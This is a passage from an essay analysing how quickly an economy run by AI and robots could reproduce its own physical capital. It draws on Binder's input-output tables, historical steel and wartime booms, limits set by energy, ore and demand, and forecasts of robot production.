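If capital grows steadily, as *e*^(*gt*), this becomes *g* × *e*^(*gt*) = *a* × *e*^(*g*(*t* − *τ*)). Dividing both sides by *e*^(*g*(*t* − *τ*)) gives

*g* × *e*^(*gτ*) = *a*

Suppose capital produces its own value in output each year, so that *a* is 1. With no delay, *g* is 1 and the doubling time is about 8 months. With a half-year delay, *g* is about 0.70, since 0.70 × *e*^0.35 is nearly 1, and the doubling time is about 12 months. With a two-year delay, *g* is about 0.43 and the doubling time is about 20 months.

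| Delay (years) | Growth rate if *a* = 1 | Growth rate if *a* = 2 | Growth rate if *a* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 1.13 | 2.65 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 1.10 |

The economy grows by a factor of *e*^(*gτ*) while a plant is under construction. Builders have to pay for each plant out of the smaller economy that existed when they started, so the delay has the same effect as making the plant *e*^(*gτ*) times as expensive. This factor rises with the growth rate, so with a two-year delay, making capital ten times as productive raises the growth rate only 2.6-fold.

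The delay in the formula is shorter than the construction time because builders buy materials gradually. If they spend evenly over a two-year project, they spend the average dollar one year before completion. The 26 months at Caofeidian therefore count as a delay of about 13 months.

### The American tables

The Binder essay cited earlier summarises *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts that applies von Neumann's method to the US government's tables for 2017, which divide the economy into 398 sectors. The capital figures come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis and cover about 60 kinds of equipment and structures. Binder adds roads, water systems and publicly owned power stations, which raises the capital total from $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

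He then replaces all workers with machines and changes nothing else about industry. A robot body costs $30,000 and, running almost without a break, does the work of about four full-time employees. Replacing any worker, including those in offices, also requires computing. A server costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and provides enough to replace 130 people.

The result depends on how intensively existing plants run. The Census Bureau asks American manufacturers how much they could produce in an emergency, running at all hours with normal stops for maintenance. Binder treats this emergency output as a realistic lower figure for a robot economy, and output from running 168 hours a week without stopping as the theoretical maximum. Each row of the table adds one assumption to those above it.

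| Assumption added | Growth rate, current use of plants | Growth rate, emergency | Growth rate, 168 hours a week | Doubling time, emergency (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 | 0.8 |
| Robots and data centres cost money | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 | 0.9 |
| Mining, oil and gas need twice as much capital | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 1.0 |
| Average delays of 1 month for equipment and 6 months for structures | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 1.2 |

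A rough calculation without the tables gives a similar answer. American GDP was about $19.5 trillion in 2017, so Binder's $34 trillion of capital was worth about 1.7 years of output. If all output went into new capital, the stock would grow by about 57% a year before wear. Equipment loses 10–20% of its value a year and structures 2–4%, which reduces the growth rate to about 50%. The earlier example of an economy with capital worth three years' output gave a much lower rate, mainly because capital totals like that include housing, which a self-copying industry does not need.

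The tables also show the mix of industries that would give the fastest growth. Construction would rise from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, machinery from 1.1% to 17.1% and primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%, so steel and cement would be far more important than they are now.

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) tentatively estimate that, with abundant AI and today's physical technology, robots might double their number in about a year. They note that the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

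Binder also ran the calculation for other rich countries, using coarser tables with 45 sectors. With free labour, the rate ranged from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, excluding Ireland and Britain because of problems with their data. He could not find reliable figures for China, which makes more than half of the world's steel.

The assumptions about robots and computers matter more than Binder's essay suggests. Binder writes that even a tenfold increase in their cost would not slow growth significantly, but in the full series it lowers the emergency rate from 0.79 to 0.46 and raises the doubling time from about 11 months to 18. His figure for the computing power needed to match a human brain comes from an estimate with a plausible range of four orders of magnitude, so the true requirement could be well over ten times his central value. Falling computing costs would work in the other direction.

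Slow construction alone would not bring the emergency growth rate down to anything like that of past booms. Before any allowance for mining costs, and with equipment delays of about five weeks, the rate is 0.66 a year if structures have an average delay of six months. That corresponds to a year of construction, about what a Chinese cement kiln took. The rate falls to 0.59 with an average delay of one year, slightly less than at Caofeidian, and to 0.48 with an average delay of two years, about what ThyssenKrupp needed in Brazil. Even at 0.48, the economy doubles in less than a year and a half.

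### Choosing different methods

American firms chose their 2017 methods when a typical worker cost $70,000 a year. Binder estimates that robots and computers could do the same work for about 8% of that wage. In Part 3 of the series, he lets producers change their methods, using only technology that exists or has existed, and assumes the shortest construction times that builders have demonstrated. The rate before these changes is 0.68.

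Binder is most confident about removing what exists only for human workers, such as offices, drivers' cabs and payroll services, which raises the rate to 0.88. Automation could also bring average factories closer to the best ones. In a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile makes about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant, and he assumes automation could close about a third of that gap.

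Shorter-lived equipment also speeds growth. A machine built to last thirty years makes sense at an interest rate of 5%, but in an economy that doubles every year, it is a negligible part of the total stock for almost all of its working life. Finally, producers could use more labour and fewer machines. Together the four changes bring the rate to between 1.28 and 1.41.

Some of the best methods may be old ones. Binder applied the calculation to American tables going back to 1947 and found that the free-labour growth rate has more than halved since then. Firms had replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also capital per tonne. He then used a computer program to choose the cheapest method for each of 97 comparable goods from the tables of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. For many heavy industrial goods, it chose methods from the oldest tables. With the most reliable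 comparisons and no provision for human workers, the growth rate was 1.12. With all 97 goods, better management and shorter-lived equipment, it reached 1.69 to 1.84.

Binder's central range is 1 to 2, or a doubling time of four to eight months. The lower end rests on firmer evidence than the upper. Removing offices from a factory without people is uncontroversial, but the figures for how much cheaper each kind of equipment could be are engineering estimates by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, not measurements. The inflation-adjusted price of a 1987 machine is also an unreliable guide to whether it can do the work of a 2017 one.

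### Payback times, and why energy limits growth first

A sector's payback time is how long its capital takes to make enough of the sector's product to replace itself, counting indirect uses. In the two-industry example, a steelworks that makes a tonne of steel a year has 0.2 tonnes of machinery, which took 0.2 tonnes of steel to make. Its payback time is therefore 0.2 years, and if nothing else had to grow, steel output could grow at a rate of 5 per year. The whole economy can grow at only 1 per year, because the machine makers also have to expand, and their payback time is 0.8 years.

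Payback times therefore give only an upper bound on growth, because they assume that other sectors can supply the sector in question without building anything. Mathematically, they are diagonal entries of a matrix with no negative entries. The matrix's largest eigenvalue is 1 ÷ *g*, which is at least as large as any diagonal entry.

Part 4 of the series computes payback times from the 2017 tables. It assumes plants run at emergency levels and excludes capital that serves only human workers. It also compares today's energy supply with that of an electrified economy powered by large solar farms.

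| Sector | Payback time, today's energy (years) | Upper bound on growth rate | Payback time, solar (years) | Upper bound on growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 0.111 | 9.0 | 0.011 | 88.6 |
| Electric power | 0.082 | 12.3 | 1.566 | 0.64 |
| Machine tools | 0.079 | 12.6 | 0.079 | 12.6 |
| Iron and steel | 0.050 | 20.1 | 0.053 | 19.0 |
| Computing | 0.028 | 35.8 | 0.028 | 35.6 |
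| Whole economy | | 1.15 | | 0.48 |

The iron and steel industry can produce the steel that went into its own plants in 0.05 years, or about 18 days. At that rate, steel output could double in less than two weeks if ore, machines, buildings and power were available on demand. The economy as a whole can grow at 1.15 per year with today's energy, about a seventeenth of the limit for steel alone, so the steel needed to build steelworks is only a small part of what holds growth back.

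With solar power, electricity is the main limit on growth. Its payback time of 1.57 years would by itself limit growth to 0.64 per year, and everything else lowers the rate to 0.48. Solar farms take a lot of energy to build, mostly at the start, and return it over decades. Fossil-fuel plants have shorter payback times because their fuel already contains energy when it is extracted.

Energy limits growth first, partly because every other industry uses it and the heaviest industries have little room to use less. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the thermodynamic minimum. Even if energy were free, the rate with today's methods would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5, and machine tools and steel would then be the main constraints.

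Binder thinks solar power could remove most of the energy limit if it came from thin plastic film with perovskite cells, staked to the ground and built to last a year instead of twenty-five. Within about ten days, the system would generate as much energy as it took to build, including storage and a 1,000 km power line. Power capacity could double in about two weeks, allowing for the factories that make the system. This goes beyond known methods, because nobody has made such cells at scale and engineers have tested the catalyst in the proposed batteries for only hundreds of hours.

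### Ore and oil in a much larger economy

Fast growth would also force miners to use poorer deposits. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how much more mining capital each metal would need as the economy grew. Iron is the easiest case, because the best ore contains only about twice as much iron as the worst that miners use. Even if miners extracted ten times as much as today, the capital needed per tonne would rise by at most 40%.

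Doubling the copper stock is harder. Miners have extracted about 800 Mt of copper ever, and nearly all of it is still in use, so doubling the stock takes about another 800 Mt. Mined ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains 0.5% today. The table assumes that capital per tonne rises in inverse proportion to the grade.

| Copper stock, relative to today | Extra copper needed (Mt) | Grade of the poorest ore used | Mining capital per tonne, relative to today |
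|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 800 | 0.37% | 1.4 times |
| 5 times | 3,200 | 0.25% | 2.0 times |
| 10 times | 7,200 | 0.15% | 3.3 times |

Estimates of all the copper that could ever be mined, including undiscovered deposits, run to 5,000–6,000 Mt. A tenfold increase would need more than that. It would also bring miners close to a grade of about 0.1%, below which copper atoms are scattered inside ordinary rock minerals and the energy needed to free them rises perhaps a hundredfold or more. At a doubling time of 1.2 years, a tenfold increase takes about four years. Aluminium, which is abundant in the earth's crust, could replace copper in most electrical uses. An aluminium cable needs 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current but weighs half as much.

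Until copper reaches that limit, poor ore slows growth only a little, because metal mining is a small part of the economy. Binder finds that doubling or tripling the capital needed for copper, nickel, lead and zinc, with a smaller increase for iron and other ores, lowers the growth rate by about 0.02.

His calculation leaves out the long lead times of real mines. But a delay works like a higher cost, so his results for more expensive mining give a rough idea of the effect. If the money for a metal mine is spent an average of three years before the mine produces anything, then at a growth rate of about 0.7 the mine is in effect eight times as expensive, and the emergency rate falls from 0.79 to about 0.71. With an average delay of five years, the mine is in effect about twenty times as expensive, and the rate falls to about 0.61, at which the economy still doubles in 14 months.

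This works only if companies open mines for an economy eight or twenty times the size of the current one. In 2002 iron ore companies did not prepare even for a tripling of Chinese imports over five years. So although the arithmetic allows fast growth with mines that are slow to open, the record gives little reason to expect companies to plan that far ahead.

Oil is a more serious limit than any metal. Producers have already extracted about half of the oil recoverable with current technology, and about 1,500 billion barrels remain. Binder estimates that doubling the world's capital stock with today's methods would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and that a fivefold increase would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion. Coal could support many doublings, and chemical plants can turn it into liquid fuel, but burning that much would do enormous damage to the climate.

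Without fossil fuels, the emergency rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power, or to 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, both at the costs forecast for 2030. These figures exclude construction delays, and four hours of storage would not power a factory through the night. Both rates are well below the 0.70 in Binder's main table, which approximates the move to renewable power by doubling mining and fuel costs. His headline doubling time of 1.2 years therefore fits an economy that still burns a lot of fossil fuel. An economy that burned none would take at least a year and a half to double with 2017 methods and conventional solar power.

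The same applies to the four to eight months in Part 3. Binder did not recalculate those figures to account for resource depletion, and many of the methods date from 1947, when American industry ran on coal. For an economy without offices and other things provided for people, Part 4 puts the growth rate at 1.15 a year with today's energy sources and 0.48 with solar, so the doubling time rises from about seven months to seventeen.

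### How far the tables can be trusted

The tables record dollars, while a growth rate for physical output should depend on tonnes and kilowatt-hours. The difference doesn't matter when a price changes equally for all buyers. If the price of machinery doubled, the machinery in every steelworks would be worth twice as many dollars, but so would the machine makers' yearly output, and the growth rate would stay the same. Using dollars does cause errors where one sector contains very different products. A dollar spent on metal can buy cheap reinforcing bar or costly alloy, but the tables treat every purchase as the average mixture.

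Computer chips are the most worrying case. The 2017 tables list chip making separately, but the capital figures cover only about 70 broad industries, and each detailed sector is assigned the average of its group. A chip factory is therefore treated as needing no more capital per dollar of output than a computer assembly plant, even though chip factories are among the most expensive buildings in the world. The tables also combine the most advanced chips with simple ones. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns, and it could not increase its output as easily as a maker of ordinary tools.

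Binder answers that chips are a small share of total capital even under pessimistic cost assumptions, and that a larger chip industry can make up for long lead times. He partly tested this by raising costs tenfold, and the economy still doubled in a year and a half. But he did not also make chip factories slower to build in that test, and the delay formula multiplies delay by cost.

The averages also understate the cost of new plant, because the government's capital figures are net of depreciation. They value a thirty-year-old rolling mill at a fraction of the price of a new one, even if it still rolls nearly as much steel. In an economy that doubled every year, almost all plant would be new and bought at full price. If building the economy's existing plant new cost twice its recorded value, the growth rate before accounting for delays would fall by at least half.

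Steel offers a rough check on Binder's payback time of 0.05 years. American planners in 1942 expected to use 0.2 to 0.4 tonnes of steel for each tonne of new yearly steel capacity, four to eight times what that payback time implies. Part of the difference reflects real progress, since most American steel now comes from furnaces that melt scrap and need no coke ovens or blast furnaces. But there is not enough scrap for steel output to double every year, so a fast-growing economy would need a much larger share of ore-based plant than the 2017 average. The tables treat the American production methods of 2017 as repeatable at any scale.

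The 2017 calculation assumes fixed methods, which makes its estimate of growth too slow in most industries. In practice, producers would replace scarce inputs, learn from repeated construction and design factories for robots. Energy, scrap and chips are therefore the main reasons industry might reproduce itself more slowly than calculated, and technology is the main reason it might do so faster.

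### The gap between the calculation and the record

| Case | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|
| World steel output, 2000–10 | 13.2 |
| World steel output, 1950–60 | 11.4 |
| Japanese steel output, 1960–70 | 4.8 |
| Chinese steel output, 2000–10 | 4.3 |
| American aluminium output, 1939–43 | 1.6 |
| American magnesium output, 1939–43 | 0.7 |
| Calculated, 2017 methods, solar or nuclear power, no delays | 1.4–1.5 |
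| Calculated, 2017 methods, with delays | 1.2 |
| Calculated, best existing or older methods | 0.3–0.7 |

The economy in this calculation doubles three to four times as fast as Chinese steel did in its best decade, and about ten times as fast as world steel. Even if new plant costs twice the tables' figure and the economy gives up fossil fuels, it would probably double about every three years, still faster than any large steel industry has sustained for a decade.

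This is good evidence that the time it takes machines to make more machines did not set the peak rates of the past, but it does not show that weak demand set them. The calculation also removes limits from the supply of workers, the share of output that people consumed, the wrong mix of industries and the caution of investors. Any of these could account for much of the gap, and the supply of workers is the obvious candidate.

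The wartime aluminium and magnesium industries grew at about the calculated pace, so builders have put up smelters that fast. This was possible because the industries were small enough to draw steel and engineers from the rest of the economy, although they needed so much electricity that its supply limited where plants could go. Nobody has observed a whole economy, with no larger one to draw on, doubling every year. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, accepts that Binder has shown such growth to be possible but thinks the analysis provides very little evidence about how likely it is.

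The calculation also assumes perfect coordination, with every industry expanding in step and materials arriving when builders need them. The United States in 1942 and the Soviet Union both tied up steel in projects they could not finish, although neither lacked orders or the will to invest. Such mistakes account for part of the gap between calculated and recorded growth, but von Neumann's equation gives no way to estimate how much.

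## What does the record imply for an automated economy?

People who expect an industrial explosion can accept that steel, cement and copper have never doubled every year for long. Their case rests on three premises:

1. The peak growth rates of past booms were not the fastest at which industry could physically expand.
2. Automation would remove the limits that did hold growth down, above all the supply of workers.
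3. The remaining limits would allow far faster growth than any on record.

If all three premises are true, an economy in which machines did all the work could double its physical output every year or two. It might not do so, because owners might prefer to consume the output and governments might forbid the factories. The premises also assume that AI and robots will one day be able to do all the work, which we cannot determine from steel statistics.

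### Past peaks as a ceiling

The first premise fits steel and cement better than copper. China finished its boom with far more mills and kilns than its customers needed, and American steel capacity grew by only 3.2% a year during the Second World War because the government wanted steel for ships and tanks rather than new mills. Copper miners, by contrast, raised output by about 2% a year between 2003 and 2011 while the price rose almost fivefold.

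Even for steel, the premise that demand limited the boom removes an objection to very fast growth but provides little evidence for it. In 2014 Chinese mills used about three-quarters of their capacity, so they could have made perhaps a third more steel, equal to about two years of growth at the boom's average pace. We don't know whether Chinese builders could have doubled the number of mills in a year, because demand never required it. The fastest known growth in China's steel capacity was just under 18% a year, in 2005–07. Evidence that industry could grow five times faster than that would have to come from outside the boom, and the main candidate is Binder's calculation of how fast industry could reproduce itself.

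### What automation would change

| Limit | A case where it mattered | Effect of automation | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply of workers | The United States in 1944 | Removes it | Factories can make more robots and computers |
| Share of output that people consume | Most peacetime economies | Eases it | Extra output can go into new plant without anyone consuming less |
| Construction time | Soviet steel, 1928–32 | Eases it | Robots can build round the clock, but concrete still has to cure |
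| Energy | American aluminium in the 1940s | Eases it slowly | Robots can build power stations, which need a lot of capital |
| Mine development | Copper since 2003 | Eases part of it | Digging could speed up, but each round of drilling depends on the last |
| Permits and land rights | The Resolution copper project | Leaves it | Governments, courts and neighbours decide |
| Doubtful demand | American steel, 1947–48 | Leaves it | Investors still have to guess what others will buy |

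The first row matters most, and it depends on how many tasks machines can take over. Tom Davidson argued in Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) that AI could plausibly raise world economic growth to 30% a year. Benjamin Jones replied in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"* that the tasks machines cannot do would hold back everything else. Farming shows how this can happen. In 2018 an Illinois farmer harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one combine harvester, but agriculture has shrunk from about half of American GDP to a couple of percent, so even enormous further gains in corn would barely raise incomes. Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson used a different value for how easily one task can replace another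 and got a fourfold rise.

Both leave out the workers who lose their old tasks and can take up the remaining ones. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, include them. If people still have to do a share *f* of tasks and machines do the rest at no cost, output rises by a factor of

(1 ÷ *f*)^(1 ÷ (1 − *σ*))

where *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if no task can make up for a shortage of another. With Davidson's value of two-thirds, automating half of all tasks raises output eightfold. With *σ* at zero and one task in 20 left to people, output rises 20-fold, which is the figure Binder gives in his essay. That is a little more than four doublings. Binder expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by then.

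The formula counts only labour, so it shows how far output could grow before people became scarce again. The speed of growth depends on the other inputs, since a 20-fold rise in output would need far more furnaces, ore and electricity. Jones's examples, such as restaurant meals, mending broken bones and travel across town, are mostly things that people consume. They give good reason to doubt that living standards would double every year, but they matter much less for steel output because steelmaking doesn't depend on them. The bottlenecks that matter for steel are tasks in the industrial chain that are hard to automate, such as repairing unusual machines or judging where to drill.

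Davidson and Hadshar expect an earlier stage in which AI directs human workers. In *The Industrial Explosion* they guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold, with better individual work doubling it, better-run firms tripling it, and office workers moving to manual jobs doubling it again. The record gives reasons to doubt that labour alone could produce so large a gain. American steel mills ran at 97.7% of capacity around the start of 1948, and better crews could not have made ten times as much steel with the same furnaces. Most of the tenfold rise would have to wait until new plant was built.

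Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how much saving 30% annual growth would require. In their model, the economy can grow that fast if the computing hardware that replaces a worker costs no more than $150,000 × *s*^(10/7), where *s* is the share of output saved. They estimate that this hardware costs about $15,000, so the required saving rate is 20%. If machines wear out at about 30% a year, the required rate doubles to 40%, which some East Asian countries have reached. The estimate leaves out robots, and it depends on how much computing it takes to do a human brain's work. If it takes ten times their central figure, they think 30% growth is unlikely at 2023 hardware prices.

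Robots can't cut construction time below a certain minimum. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that builders match the fastest demonstrated times and that permits take no time at all. Even then, concrete has to harden, furnace linings have to cure, and a wafer of advanced chips spends about 90 days in the factory. Binder uses manufacturing times and ignores order queues, so a large power transformer counts as three months' work even though buyers wait years for one. This is reasonable for an economy that already has enough transformer factories, but a country that started expanding today would have to wait in the queue.

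The assumption about permits is harder to defend. Robots could prepare the environmental studies faster and build a less damaging mine, but they could not settle a dispute like the one over sacred land at Resolution.

Binder replies that a ban in one place sends the factories elsewhere. If one American state forbids them, its neighbours get the profits, and if the United States holds back, China gains a much larger industrial base. Indonesia supports this argument, since its government wanted a nickel industry and nearly tripled output in eleven years, regardless of what other countries did. But copper deposits cannot move, so the argument applies better to factories than to mines.

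Erdil and Besiroglu also think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They cite how smugglers defeated Britain's attempt, from the 1780s to the 1840s, to keep its industrial methods at home by banning the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machines. The parallel is weaker than it looks, because stopping knowledge from leaving a country is much harder than refusing to license a mine inside it. Local resistance could make growth very uneven without stopping it worldwide.

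### Who would buy it?

A reader commenting on an instalment of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would buy a car every other day if the economy kept doubling. People might run out of uses for more steel long before industry reached the limit of what it could produce.

Samuel Hammond makes the argument at more length in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). Production earns a profit only if someone buys the result. If owners spent all their income on more capital, he argues, output would grow much faster than consumption, profits would collapse and the economy would fill with the equivalent of China's ghost cities. He accepts that governments can correct a temporary shortage of demand, but he sees a deeper limit in the time people have to enjoy things. The comedian Jay Leno owns far more cars than he can drive, and Hammond regards most of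 them as savings. As goods became cheap, people would spend more of their money on what stayed scarce, such as other people's time.

The usual reply is that investment is also demand. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, steelworks buy machinery and machine makers buy steel, so output can grow without consumers buying more. Another reader of the series compared this to building automated factories on an alien planet, where the factories keep doubling whether or not the local animals want their products. The first reader answered that this comparison leaves out the owners, who control the factories and need a reason to want more of them.

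People's ordinary wants would probably create enough demand for the next few doublings of output. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Steel stocks provide a separate check. In rich countries they stop growing at about 13 tonnes per person, so 8.2 billion people would need about 107,000 Mt. If world output doubled every year from its 2025 level of 1,849 Mt, mills could make that much in five or six years, even starting from no stock. After that, they would need buyers who wanted much more steel than Americans or Germans now use, or buyers with other motives.

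Rivalry is the most likely of those motives. Suppose two countries start with equal economies that can each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half. After two years the first produces more than twice as much as the second. The same calculation applies to firms competing for customers. A government that fears its neighbours may want factories for their own sake, so the number it wants isn't limited by what people need to live comfortably.

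Wartime steel complicates this, because the American government put ships and tanks, which add nothing to productive capacity, ahead of new steelworks. Rivalry increases demand for output of all kinds, but it favours reinvestment only while both sides expect the fight to be years away. The Soviet Union reinvested on this basis in the 1930s, as does any firm that accepts losses now to dominate a market later.

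China's experience partly supports Hammond's fear. State-financed building kept steel and cement output growing for years after private buyers would have stopped, but caused heavy losses. A government can therefore sustain reinvestment for a long time with little consumer demand, as long as someone is willing to pay for the waste.

American technology companies are now making a bet of this kind. Unlike the steelmakers of 1947, they are building ahead of demand. The five largest spent $380 billion on capital in 2025, and forecasters expect them to spend about twice that in 2026. Wachter and Wachter (2026) warn in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match. If the profits failed to appear, lenders would probably become as cautious as the steelmakers were.

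### How much slower growth is when people consume

Even eager investors would consume something. Binder uses a standard economic rule for how people divide income between the present and the future:

growth rate = (*r* − *ρ*) ÷ *η*

where *r* is the return on capital, here the von Neumann rate, *ρ* is how strongly people discount the future, and *η* is how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. With construction delays and emergency use of plants, the maximum rate is 0.59 a year. Allowing for consumption lowers it to 0.32, so the doubling time rises from 1.2 years to about 2.2. If plants run every hour of the week, it is about 1.2 years even with consumption.

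His results match a discount rate of about 10% a year and an *η* of 1.5. Published estimates of *η* run from about 1 to 2, which gives a doubling time of 1.4 to 2.8 years at the same discount rate. A discount rate of 10% is high, but it might suit owners who feared that a war or accident would destroy their investment.

Binder's essay gives a faster doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output. That implies a maximum growth rate of about 0.83 per year, close to his result before construction delays. With delays included, reinvesting half gives a doubling time of about 2.3 years. On his assumptions, then, "every two years or so" describes an automated economy with human consumers better than "every year".

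### Starting from today's economy

All these rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The United States devotes about 1% of output to machinery, and the fastest-growing economy would devote 17%. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long the change would take.

Binder first works through a simple version. Investors put a share *s* of GDP each year into a separate group of automated factories, which reinvest everything and grow at a rate *g*. If capital is worth *k* years of output, the automated factories produce as much as the whole original economy after

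ln(1 + *g* × *k* ÷ *s*) ÷ *g*

years. The United States puts about 13% of GDP into physical capital. If all of it went into automated factories, Binder finds that total output would double in about five years. With only 0.1% of GDP, it would take about twelve. Using 0.6 for *g* and 3 for *k* gives similar figures, 4.5 and 12.5 years. A 130-fold difference in funding changes the date by only eight years, because the factories soon finance most of their own growth. A few willing investors could therefore start the process, provided that nobody stopped them.

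The fuller version divides the American economy into 71 sectors. A planner chooses each sector's output and investment, limited by the sector's capacity and the goods other sectors can spare. Consumption may not fall below today's level. To do best, the planner should move quickly to the mix of goods that grows fastest, expand in that mix, and shift towards other goods only near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver going a long way does best to get onto the main road first.

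Sectors grow at very different speeds, so Binder follows utilities, the slowest-growing of the most important sectors. They matter because nearly everything needs energy, and they grow slowly because power stations require a lot of capital.

| Assumptions | Energy output doubles after | Quadruples after | Eight times after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, plants used as now | 4.1 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
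| Robots and computing cost money, plants used as now | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| The same, with plants running day and night | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |
| Day-and-night running, half of output saved, half-year delays | 4.3 years | 6.6 years | |

The first three rows assume that new plant starts work at once and that consumption stays flat. The last row is more realistic, and Binder considers four to five years the most plausible range for the first doubling. The second doubling takes about half as long. If people saved 30% and plants took a year on average to come into use, the first doubling would still take less than seven years. Saving more than about 70% makes no difference, because at that rate the machine makers and builders are already expanding as fast as they can.

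This is a supply limit that money cannot remove. Energy output cannot double within two years of full automation even if people reinvest everything they can. Tearing down existing buildings for their parts would save a few months at most. The country has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, but most of them are in use, and houses are of little use for making machine tools. Carmakers could switch to making tanks in 1942 because their plants were already full of suitable machines.

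In his essay, Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and builders in the early years of an automated economy, so physical goods would become more expensive before they became cheaper. Factories might hire more people for a while.

The first doubling, in 4.3 years, needs growth of about 17% a year, which is not far outside past experience. Chinese power companies increased their generating capacity by about a fifth in 2006. The second doubling, in 2.3 years, needs 35% a year, and no large country has expanded its power supply that fast. The record therefore supports the first doubling in Binder's path much better than the growth after it.

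The world is better prepared than the United States to increase steel output. In Binder's model, American output of metals and machinery can double within months, partly because the country starts with so little of either. The world's existing mills could make about a third more steel than they do now. Outside the model, the first surge in metals would come from restarting idle furnaces, and new steelworks would follow a year or two later.

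Binder's planner also coordinates every industry perfectly, so its path is the fastest his assumptions allow, and a real economy would take longer. But much of the shift towards machinery and automation might happen before AI could do every job, which would shorten the transition.

### How quickly robots could arrive

The calculation so far assumes that someone has already learned to make good robots in quantity. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a paper by Denain and Rivière (2026) for the research group Epoch AI, examines how quickly factories could make robots if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. It estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots, 81,000 four-legged robots and 570,000 robotic arms in 2025. Humanoid output has been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base and mostly for research and marketing.

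The first question is how much production sped up when demand suddenly jumped. The "before" and "after" columns give the factor by which output grew each year, and the last column gives their ratio.

| Case | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
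| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small camera-guided drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière take 1.4 to 2.2 as the range for the most comparable cases. This range gives robots doubling times of 10 to 16 months for established types and five to eight months for four-legged ones. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, the same method would give 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

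They then check for obstacles. A car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and they think six to nine months is possible in China if cost is not a constraint. Western projects usually take two years or more, although companies can refit an existing car plant in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, some 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run the plants. Neither workers nor floor space looks like a serious obstacle.

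The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A simple humanoid needs six planetary and four cycloidal reducers. Manufacturers now make about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough of each type for about 500,000 humanoids if no other machine used any. Robots with dexterous hands might need three times as many reducers.

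Reducers are mostly investment-limited, in the terms used for steel. Making them requires accuracy to a few thousandths of a millimetre but no clean rooms, and Chinese firms are already expanding. Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could raise output 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand jumped, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

Their final figures are lower than the wartime multipliers suggest. They consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, and they think anything above 15 million would need unusual luck. Most of the first year after the jump goes into building factories, which leaves about two years of full-speed growth. They also assume that ordinary human managers and workers do everything, and they mostly leave out robots that help build more robots. That feedback drives Binder's growth, but it could not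 matter much until a large number of capable robots were at work.

The two forecasts are therefore closer than they look, because most of the difference comes after the period that Denain and Rivière cover. Binder's model passes 20 million robots in about the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. If one robot replaces four workers, 10 million robots a year would add the equivalent of about 1% of the world's workforce annually. That could transform particular industries by 2031 without noticeably speeding up world steel output.

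The wartime multipliers do not apply to the whole economy, because they come from industries small enough to draw on a much larger economy. Robot production could also do this at first. Ten million robots weighing 100 kg each would contain about 1 Mt of material, compared with annual steel production of 1,849 Mt. The factories and power stations the robots then built would need far more material.

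### Could robots double every year?

Davidson and Hadshar's estimate that robots might double in about a year rests on two rough methods. The first compares the value that American manufacturers add in a year with the value of their plants and equipment. In 2022 the ratio was about one half, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Running factories day and night would shorten that, and they think better management by AI could make plants two to four times as productive. These adjustments bring their estimate down to a year or less.

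Their other method estimates how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and twice as productively would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. They then lengthen this to between one and two years, because robot makers would need new factories and would pay heavily to build them fast. Without the cost of human engineers and managers, the estimate falls to about a year.

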